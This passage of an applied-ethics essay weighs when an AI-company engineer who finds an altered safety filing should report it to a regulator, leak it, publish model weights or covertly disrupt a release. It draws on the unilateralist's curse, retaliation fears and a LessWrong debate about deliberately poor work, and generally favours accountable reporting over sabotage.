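When the correlation is 1, all 20 people make the same judgment, so the group is no more likely than one person to act wrongly. At a correlation of 0.5, they still disagree enough to make the group about four times as likely as one person to act wrongly.

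Shared errors make harm less likely when a single mistake is enough to cause it, but more likely when a second check could catch the mistake. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper about teams of AI agents, gives an example with two judgments that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If harm follows when either is wrong, it occurs 36 per cent of the time with independent errors and 20 per cent with fully shared errors. If harm follows only when both are wrong, the figures are 4 per cent and 20 per cent.

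A leak of weights resembles the first arrangement, because one mistaken person is enough to cause it. A report resembles the second, because a wrongful intervention requires both the worker and the regulator to be mistaken. The 15.4 per cent figure therefore depends on the regulator making up its own mind. If the regulator believed whoever reported, the chance of a wrongful intervention would go back up to 96.8 per cent. The engineer can help by sending the original test results along with her interpretation, so that the regulator can look for another explanation or repeat the tests.

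The same caution applies if she asks AI models for a second opinion. Li and Hai collected judgments from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When asked again, the same model usually repeated its mistakes, and a majority of three answers from one model was barely better than a single answer. Models from different families also shared many errors. These tasks did not involve moral judgments, but agreement from three models may still support the engineer's view much less than agreement from three independent people would.

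### Would the principle have silenced Ellsberg?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle seems to imply, uncomfortably, that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers. Many people had clearance to read them, and most presumably did not think that giving them to the press would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among these people and followed the result, he would apparently have kept quiet.

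One of their replies is that people may remember successful cases of acting alone better than mistaken ones, because the successes may have been rarer but more dramatic. That could be true in general, but it does not show that Ellsberg was wrong.

A more useful reply is that he could have imagined a wider vote. The war affected millions of people who had no access to the papers, and many of those people might have wanted to read them. Outsiders can't judge a secret without learning it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), which gives an earlier version of the argument, therefore suggests imagining that they knew the secret, and then asking whether they would want it released in the real world, where most people don't know it.

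This makes the imaginary vote fairer, but an engineer can easily imagine a public that agrees with her. That danger is greater with model weights than with Ellsberg's papers. Voters had a strong claim to know how their government was conducting a war. If everyone affected could vote on releasing a dangerous model, the voters would include hospital patients whom criminals might harm with it, and it is hard to see why they would agree.

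Bostrom and colleagues also argue that the curse may have done some good by offsetting a different bias. If people are usually too afraid or too deferential to act alone, the curse could bring them closer to acting alone as often as they should. In the 2013 version, they recognise that removing only one of the two biases could make things worse.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as nearly all that matters. It argues that people already hold back because of loyalty, conformity and the fear of prison or a ruined career, so a general principle of conformity would only add to the pressure. Its examples of people who were right to act alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It recommends arguing about the specific harm an act might do instead of appealing to a general rule.

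The examples prove less than they seem to, because the model assumes that everyone in the group wants the common good and differs only about how to achieve it. Tubman had no reason to treat slaveholders' opinions as honest estimates of the common good. Similarly, a commenter on the essay points out that many of the people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. This seems the best answer to the Ellsberg objection, since Ellsberg had less reason to defer to colleagues whose reputations depended on keeping the secret.

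AI companies can also give their staff reasons to keep quiet that have nothing to do with the public good. According to The Information, OpenAI faced criticism in May 2024 over a policy that required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. OpenAI has since dropped the policy. While it was in force, a former employee might have stayed silent only to keep her shares.

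Conformity can also help a harmful group stay together. The 2013 paper describes a hypothetical cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss could destroy by leaving. The public is better off if each boss follows his own judgment. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* raises a related suspicion that some people who invoke the curse to justify censorship really want to protect an interest group's power. A manager might similarly use the argument to discourage staff from going to a regulator. He would be misusing it, because a worker who reports is not imposing her decision on anyone.

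Armstrong's view lies between these positions. He thinks that markets, courts and regulators already control the curse in much of ordinary life, so people often don't need to worry about it, but that they need to be more careful with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, where society has little experience. In 2016 he gave future artificial intelligence as an example of all three. The essay's objection is therefore much stronger against a rule for all of life than against a rule for releasing the weights of a powerful model.

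### How fear changes the calculation

Fear is probably the most common reason people stay silent about a wrong they would like to expose. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, notes that employees often see wrongdoing long before the government does but may not come forward because they fear retaliation. The policy brief *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* reports that anonymous surveys have found this fear among AI workers.

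Suppose that only 5 per cent of the people who favour an act dare to carry it out. If the act is harmful, with a value of −1, each of the 20 workers now has a 0.8 per cent chance of doing it (5 per cent of 15.9 per cent), and the chance that at least one does it falls from 96.8 to 14.7 per cent. But fear also makes good acts less likely. If the act has a value of +1, the chance that at least one worker does it falls from almost 100 to 57.7 per cent.

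The 5 per cent is an assumption. AIWI, which studies how staff at AI companies raise concerns, has invited employees of six of the largest developers to take an anonymous survey. Its planned report may give a better idea of how many hold back.

Fear is a poor way to prevent mistakes because it stops people regardless of whether they are right. Choosing one of the 20 at random and letting that person decide would prevent nearly as many harmful acts as fear does, and would allow 84.1 per cent of the good ones. Still, fear is better than nothing when no one reviews the decision. The table compares acts that workers can take alone, such as leaking weights, with interventions that need a regulator's approval.

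| Who decides | Harmful act happens | Good act happens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any worker, without fear | 96.8% | almost 100% | 3 points |
| Any worker, but only 5% dare | 14.7% | 57.7% | 43 points |
| Regulator, and workers report without fear | 15.4% | 84.1% | 69 points |
| Regulator, but only 5% dare to report | 2.3% | 48.5% | 46 points |

If good and harmful acts are equally common and equally important, fear improves the result when any worker can act alone, because almost nothing else stops the harmful acts. It makes the result worse when workers report to a regulator, because the regulator already stops most harmful acts. Fear then prevents another 13 per cent of the harmful acts, but it also prevents 36 per cent of the good ones.

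These figures support protecting people who report to regulators, even if some will be mistaken, but they do not support the same protection for people who release weights. The figures also depend on the regulator taking good reports seriously. If it ignored nine out of ten reports at random, good interventions would happen only about 8 per cent of the time, and workers would have a much stronger reason to take the evidence to a careful editor.

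Fear also affects how much the engineer should learn from her colleagues' silence. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good (worth +1) or bad (worth −1), and her own estimate favours it, which raises the chance that it is good to 84 per cent. If 19 equally informed colleagues could have done it without fear and none did, she is almost certainly wrong. But if just 5 per cent of those in favour would have dared, their inaction only lowers that chance to about 73 per cent.

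She should therefore try to find out why they have not acted. If several colleagues tell her in private that they have studied the evidence and think releasing the weights would be dangerous, she should count that heavily against releasing them. If they say they agree with her but have mortgages to pay, their inaction is hardly evidence that she is wrong. She needs to discount her judgment much less when deciding whether to send the altered filing to a regulator. The regulator can reject her report if she is wrong, and nobody else may send one because her colleagues fear retaliation.

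The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. That is a reasonable concern about public disclosures but a much weaker objection to protecting confidential reports, since a regulator can examine those without publishing the secrets in them.

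## One case worked through, and the cases that break the usual order

The engineer who found the altered safety filing has to compare her options, and the comparison depends on further facts. Suppose that when she asked her manager why he had cut the finding about attacks on hospitals, he told her to drop the matter. She has the original results and the filed version. The release is three weeks away. The board meets next week, and an independent regulator can delay the release. She is one of 20 people who could copy the model's weights.

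She has six options. She can report to the board or the regulator, or give the test report to a journalist. She can send a website the whole test archive, which also contains colleagues' messages and the prompts that got the model to help with attacks. She can publish the weights, openly refuse to work on the release, or secretly disrupt it. She would give her name in every case except the last.

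### The six options compared

A high entry in the table counts in her favour under reversibility, publicity and accountability, but against her under third-party harm. The last column shows how much she should discount her own judgment because other people could also act.

| Option | Reversibility | Publicity | Accountability | Third-party harm | Discount for acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
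| Report to the board or regulator | High: either can close the case if she is wrong | Low at first: only investigators see the report | High: investigators know her name and answer to others | Low: investigators can keep names confidential | Small: somebody else decides whether to delay the release |
| Give the test report to a journalist | Partial: a newspaper can correct its story but cannot make the report secret again | High: readers see the evidence and know who chose it | High: her employer and the courts can question her | Moderate: innocent colleagues may suffer from the scandal | Moderate: an editor must agree, but she could try another |
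| Give away the whole archive | Low: nobody can recall it | Partial: anyone can read it, but her accusation explains only a few pages | Partial: she cannot answer for pages she never read | High: it exposes private messages and dangerous prompts | Large: nobody edits the material first |
| Publish the weights | None: nobody can recall the copies | High: she explains her reasons to everyone | High: a court can try her, though it cannot undo the harm | Possibly very high: criminals can use the model unobserved | Very large: any of 20 people could do it, and nobody reviews the decision |
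| Openly refuse to work on the release | High: she can return to the work if she changes her mind | High within the company: colleagues hear her reasons | High: her manager knows whom to question | Low: colleagues may have to take over her tasks | Small: the company can continue without her |
| Covertly disrupt the release | Uncertain: repair depends on when somebody notices | None: colleagues do not know that anyone objected | None: nobody knows whom to question | Uncertain: users and colleagues may rely on damaged work | Large: the most worried worker overrules everyone else |

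The engineer should report the altered filing now. She can also refuse to work on the release, but refusing alone would leave the regulator with a false filing.

Giving the test report to a journalist does fairly well in the table, but she does not yet have grounds for it, because the regulator has three weeks to act. If the regulator ignored her evidence without giving a reason, she would have a strong case for going to the press. She would still have no case for giving away the archive, since the test report alone proves her accusation. She also has no grounds for covert disruption while the regulator can delay the release.

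Publishing the weights fails because the weights don't show that anyone altered a filing. She might argue instead that the public should have the model so that a few companies don't control the technology. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar argument from the 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy let a small security elite decide nuclear policy, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping more countries get the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong. But the magazine's readers still needed rare materials and a large industry to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights needs only computers to run it.

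### Why the entries do not add up to a score

Suppose someone scores each option 0, 1 or 2 in each column, with 2 the best. Publishing the weights under her own name scores 2 for publicity, 2 for accountability and 0 in the other columns, for a total of 4. An anonymous leak of the test report might score 0 for accountability and 1 in each of the other columns, also for a total of 4. The totals are equal, but publishing the weights permanently gives criminals a dangerous tool, while leaking the report exposes a company that deceived its regulator.

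Counting reversibility more heavily would separate these two acts, but it would also count too heavily against leaks of harmless documents, which nobody can recall either. How much one test matters also depends on the results of the others. If the engineer puts her name to a newspaper story, people can question her choice of documents and correct a false impression. Signing a release of model weights would let a court punish her, but the copies would remain. The columns also overlap. Acting alone is more dangerous when an act is irreversible, so adding up the columns would partly count the same fault twice.

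Philosophers disagree about whether reasons combine by addition. *A Dilemma for Reasons Additivity* (2021) argues that they do not. Sometimes either of two factors is enough to mean that a person ought to do something, and sometimes both are needed. According to the paper, an additive model can accommodate one of these patterns but not the other. The engineer's case seems to contain both patterns. Either the danger to patients or her own part in the deception could give her a duty to speak. But a leak to the press needs both a serious wrong and good evidence of it, so even perfect evidence of a trivial wrong would not be enough.

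Adding up factors can also make doubtful arguments look sound. *The Significance of Value Additivity* recounts an example from the philosopher James Rachels, in which two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither man seems worse than the other, so Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either. Shelly Kagan, who named the supposed mistake in *The additive fallacy* (1988), thinks that such arguments rely on the unstated assumption that value is additive. If it isn't, a factor that makes no difference in one case could make a large difference in another.

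Secrecy can count against sabotage even though it does not make a report to a regulator wrong, because nobody can examine sabotage that stays hidden. A saboteur might cite confidential reports in defense of secrecy, but a regulator can examine those.

A rule that every act must pass every test would not work either, because it would condemn the confidential report for not being public. It is better to ask what could go wrong because of each failed test, and whether anything else would prevent it. The regulator's power to investigate makes up for the public not knowing about the report, but nothing makes up for losing control of the weights.

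### If the regulator is complicit

Suppose a senior official at the regulator helped the company prepare the altered filing. Reporting to that regulator might then only warn the company. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to existing institutions can mean deferring to biased ones. If the regulator would approve whatever the company sent, it could no longer independently check anyone's judgment.

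The engineer should look for another authority, such as a prosecutor or a legislative committee. If she can't find one that is independent and able to act in time, giving the test report to a journalist becomes justified. The European Union's whistleblowing directive (2024) allows a worker to go public without reporting first when an authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer. The case for publishing the weights is no stronger, because they are still not evidence. The case for covert disruption is no stronger either, as long as a newspaper can expose both the company and the official.

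She needs evidence of complicity, though, and a slow or unwelcome answer is not enough. Under the directive, authorities should acknowledge most reports within seven days. Where they are allowed to close a case as clearly minor, they must give their reasons to the person who reported it. If an engineer finds those reasons unconvincing, that is not evidence of complicity.

A warning may also never reach the people it was meant for. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders recalls a Manhattan Project petition in which the physicist Leo Szilárd and other scientists asked President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender before using the atomic bomb. Somebody diverted the petition, and Truman never received it. If the engineer's report to the board passes through her manager, she should check that the directors have read it before concluding that they ignored it.

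### If serious harm is hours away

A release tonight might not cause serious harm tonight. Suppose instead that the engineer discovers at midnight that a customer with early access is using the model to break into a particular hospital's network, and the regulator's office doesn't open until nine.

She should immediately call the company's security staff, the police and the hospital. The call to the hospital is a leak by the definition used here, because the hospital has no authority over the company or its secrets. It is also clearly right, because it gives one fact to people who need it to protect their patients, and people could die if she waited until morning to make a proper report.

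If nobody at the company answers, she would also be justified in cutting off that customer for the night and telling the company at once, since she has no reason to hide it. Cutting off the customer resembles knocking a gun out of an attacker's hand, because she can see who is creating the danger and who will suffer. The emergency doesn't give her a reason to release the archive or the weights, because neither would make a patient safer that night.

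People can honestly misjudge how urgent a danger is. Bostrom and colleagues tell the story of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later joined the Manhattan Project and left it after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, but by then he could no longer decide what happened to the bomb. An engineer who thinks she has only hours to act should ask exactly what will happen when they run out, and whether anyone could still stop it afterwards.

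### If the disruption is small, announced and quickly repaired

Suppose the engineer delays the release by one day without destroying anything. She immediately tells the board, the regulator and her colleagues that she did it and why, and anyone in charge can lift the delay. If her job allows her to call such a halt, this is not sabotage. Otherwise it is still sabotage by definition, but it has much more in common with civil disobedience than with secretly damaging a model.

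The disruption is now easier to defend, even though she gave no advance warning, because other people can see what she did, question her about it and reverse it. This small act of sabotage is also easier to defend than giving away the archive, which would permanently expose people who had done nothing wrong.

She still needs a reason for the delay, for example that the regulator can examine the model tomorrow but not today. Other people may also follow her example, and if each of the 20 workers claimed the right to one day's delay, the release could slip by almost three weeks without anyone having decided that it should. The halt should therefore end once somebody with authority has looked at the evidence, and a worker who dislikes the answer should not impose another halt.

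### If the report names private people

Suppose a hospital let the engineer's team test whether the model could write convincing fake messages, and the test report names six nurses who fell for them. Giving that report to a journalist would humiliate the nurses, and readers don't need their names to see that the company hid the result. The engineer should first remove the names, along with the hospital's name if it could identify the nurses. Sharing the edited report with a journalist is then about as defensible as in the original case. Giving away the archive becomes even worse, because she cannot check every page for people like the nurses.

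The verdict on reporting to the regulator hardly changes. Under the European directive, authorities must not collect personal data clearly irrelevant to a report, and must delete any they collect by accident. While they investigate, they must also protect the identity of the accused, who keep the presumption of innocence and the right to be heard. A newspaper, by contrast, may give the manager only an afternoon to comment.

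The directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. If an engineer invented an accusation against her manager and reported it through the proper channel, that would be worse than an honest leak.

### If several colleagues independently agree

Suppose two colleagues, working separately and without having seen the engineer's results, also conclude that the public should know about the danger. In the simplest version of the model of independent errors, a disclosure starts out as likely to do good as harm, and each person judges it correctly about 84 per cent of the time. If all three favour it, the chance that it would do good rises from 84 to more than 99 per cent. But if three other colleagues studied the same question and opposed it, the chance would fall to 50 per cent. The engineer should therefore look for people who disagree as carefully as she looks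 for allies.

She also has to decide whom to ask. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among only those able to act can be skewed, because some people may have given up that ability after deciding that the act was wrong. If she asked only colleagues with access to the weights, she would miss a former teammate who gave up his access because he thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that it may be unfair to count the vote of a country that wants a vote on an international project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Similarly, an engineer who consults her colleagues but would leak the material whatever they said is not deferring to them.

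Agreement among the three employees reduces the discount for acting alone, so it strengthens the case for a report and, if the regulator fails, for giving the test report to a journalist. It does much less to justify publishing the weights, because the three can still be wrong about what strangers will do, nobody could correct their mistake, and they cannot consent on behalf of the patients who might suffer. Agreement weakens the case for covert disruption, because three people can sign a report or refuse together, and the company will find them harder to ignore or replace than one.

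### What a ranking of kinds can settle

Ranking whistleblowing above leaking, and leaking above sabotage, is a reasonable starting point. A body with authority can check a claim before acting on it, a newspaper can check it less thoroughly, and nobody checks secret damage beforehand. But these differences describe typical cases. The midnight call to the hospital is a leak and the one-day halt is sabotage, yet both can be easier to defend than a careless whistleblowing report that reveals a witness's name to a manager.

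A ranking of these acts is most useful to people who have to decide before they know the facts. A legislature writing a general law cannot foresee every emergency, so it can sensibly protect reports to regulators more fully than disclosures to the press, and leave sabotage unprotected. Someone judging a particular act knows more about it than the legislature did, and should take those facts into account.

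### Is deliberately poor work sabotage?

Some workers who object to a project stay on it and do their jobs badly, rather than refusing the work or damaging the project. Early unions counted this as sabotage, but few people today would call a half-hearted programmer a saboteur.

*Environmental Activism*, a set of teaching slides, gives the philosopher Michael Martin's definition of environmental sabotage. It requires, among other things, that the person aims to stop or slow something she believes is harmful, acts from moral or religious concern, and breaks the law. Deliberately poor work can meet the first two conditions but usually breaks no criminal law. Under the broader definition used here, such work is sabotage if the worker means to disrupt the project. A worker who does everything her contract requires but no more has not committed sabotage.

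In 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI employees*, urged the company's staff to stop doing good work. Its author was angry that OpenAI had agreed to work with the US military, and claimed that it would help to build automated weapons and mass surveillance systems that its competitor Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds to make. Others were telling OpenAI's staff that they had a duty to resign. The author thought that went too far, and that staff only had a duty to stop working well.

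The author argues that cancelling subscriptions puts little pressure on OpenAI, because most of its money comes from investors, who hope its products will replace employees. Its staff have more influence, and the author thinks they risk little by using it, since anyone OpenAI dismissed could easily find another job. In the replies, the author adds that people who joined OpenAI for its original mission owe it no loyalty, because the company first abandoned that mission. It began as a philanthropic project to benefit humanity, then sought profit and military work. A commenter who supports part of the argument says that employees agree to do certain work for pay, and do not promise to serve whatever the chief executive thinks is best for the company.

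This is a serious argument about what workers owe an employer that has changed its purpose, but the post's evidence is weaker. Another commenter pointed out that it omitted public statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opposing the government's measures against Anthropic. The author admitted to writing the post quickly and offered to take it down and write a better one.

Several replies object to the dishonesty. One accepts that sabotage might sometimes be justified, but calls thinking a company unethical "far too low a bar" for it. That seems right, because if everyone followed such a rule, a hospital could not rely on a nurse who disapproved of its management, and she could not rely on the pharmacist. Another commenter distinguishes benevolence from trustworthiness. Colleagues can't easily tell whether someone who breaks her word is doing it for the good of humanity, so they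 need to know that she will deal fairly with them even when she disagrees. If she secretly turns against one employer, later employers and colleagues may reasonably wonder whether she will do the same to them.

The author replies by comparing the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best in the long run by cooperating, but each can gain in a single round by betraying the other. The author thinks OpenAI's leaders broke their side of the bargain and deserve betrayal in return. A commenter answers with a version of the game in which players sometimes betray by accident. Each player can then come to feel that the other keeps betraying him, and both can keep retaliating although neither meant to start. Retaliating with poor work also harms the wrong people, because executives made the agreement with the military but the engineer's colleagues would be the first to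 suffer from her mistakes.

Another reply separates covert sabotage from working to rule, in which staff do only what the rules or their contracts require. Its author thinks that working to rule can be done without outright lies and is probably justified if an employer is evil, but doubts that staff should go further in this case. The difference depends largely on what colleagues believe. An engineer who stops working at weekends has kept her promise, and her team can plan around it. If she lets her team believe that she is doing her best when she isn't, they will rely on work that she knows is poor.

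Poor work may not slow the company down much, either. One commenter predicts that some staff would stop trying and others would not, which would make OpenAI's systems less safe without delaying them. The people most likely to take the advice are those most worried about harm, and some of them work on safety. One commenter fears that weakening OpenAI would help less careful companies win, while another replies that AI development would slow down if the leading companies dropped out. A single engineer is unlikely to know which of them is right.

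### Open refusal compared

The claim that OpenAI's staff can afford to lose their jobs supports open refusal as much as it supports deliberately poor work. An engineer who doesn't fear dismissal can tell her manager which task she will not do and why. The company can then answer her, give the task to someone else or change its plans, and colleagues who agree can join her.

William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, describes how open objection changed a policy there. The first draft of the company's policy on dangerous models did not say whether it would release a model it had rated a critical risk. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release such a model unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and the company made that promise. If they had protested by working slowly or carelessly instead, executives could not have learned from this what the policy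 lacked.

The success was limited. The chief executive could still overrule the company's safety advisers, and Saunders eventually resigned, as did many or all of the others who had spoken up. He recommends principles that limit the damage if the person following them is wrong. When a worker can no longer uphold her principles inside an organisation, he thinks the safest default is to leave. He mentions wartime sabotage of heavy-water production in Norway as an alternative to racing for a dangerous technology, but he would not condone similar acts against AI projects today, or by anyone other than a government.

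*OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a similar complaint, that OpenAI has broken its charter. It recommends pressuring the company from outside, including by trying to hold it liable for harm. People can do this without deceiving anyone they work with.

A weakness of open refusal is that the company may replace the engineer. One defender of the LessWrong post argues that someone who stays could become a whistleblower or gain enough influence to improve the company. That is a good reason to stay, but not to work badly. The engineer can refuse one task and do the rest of her job properly. A worker who cannot leave or refuse, such as a forced labourer, has a much stronger excuse for working badly in secret.

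If the engineer secretly did her work badly, she could also ruin her report about the altered filing. If the company found out, it would have a legitimate reason to dismiss her, and the regulator would have to wonder whether she had run the hospital tests properly.
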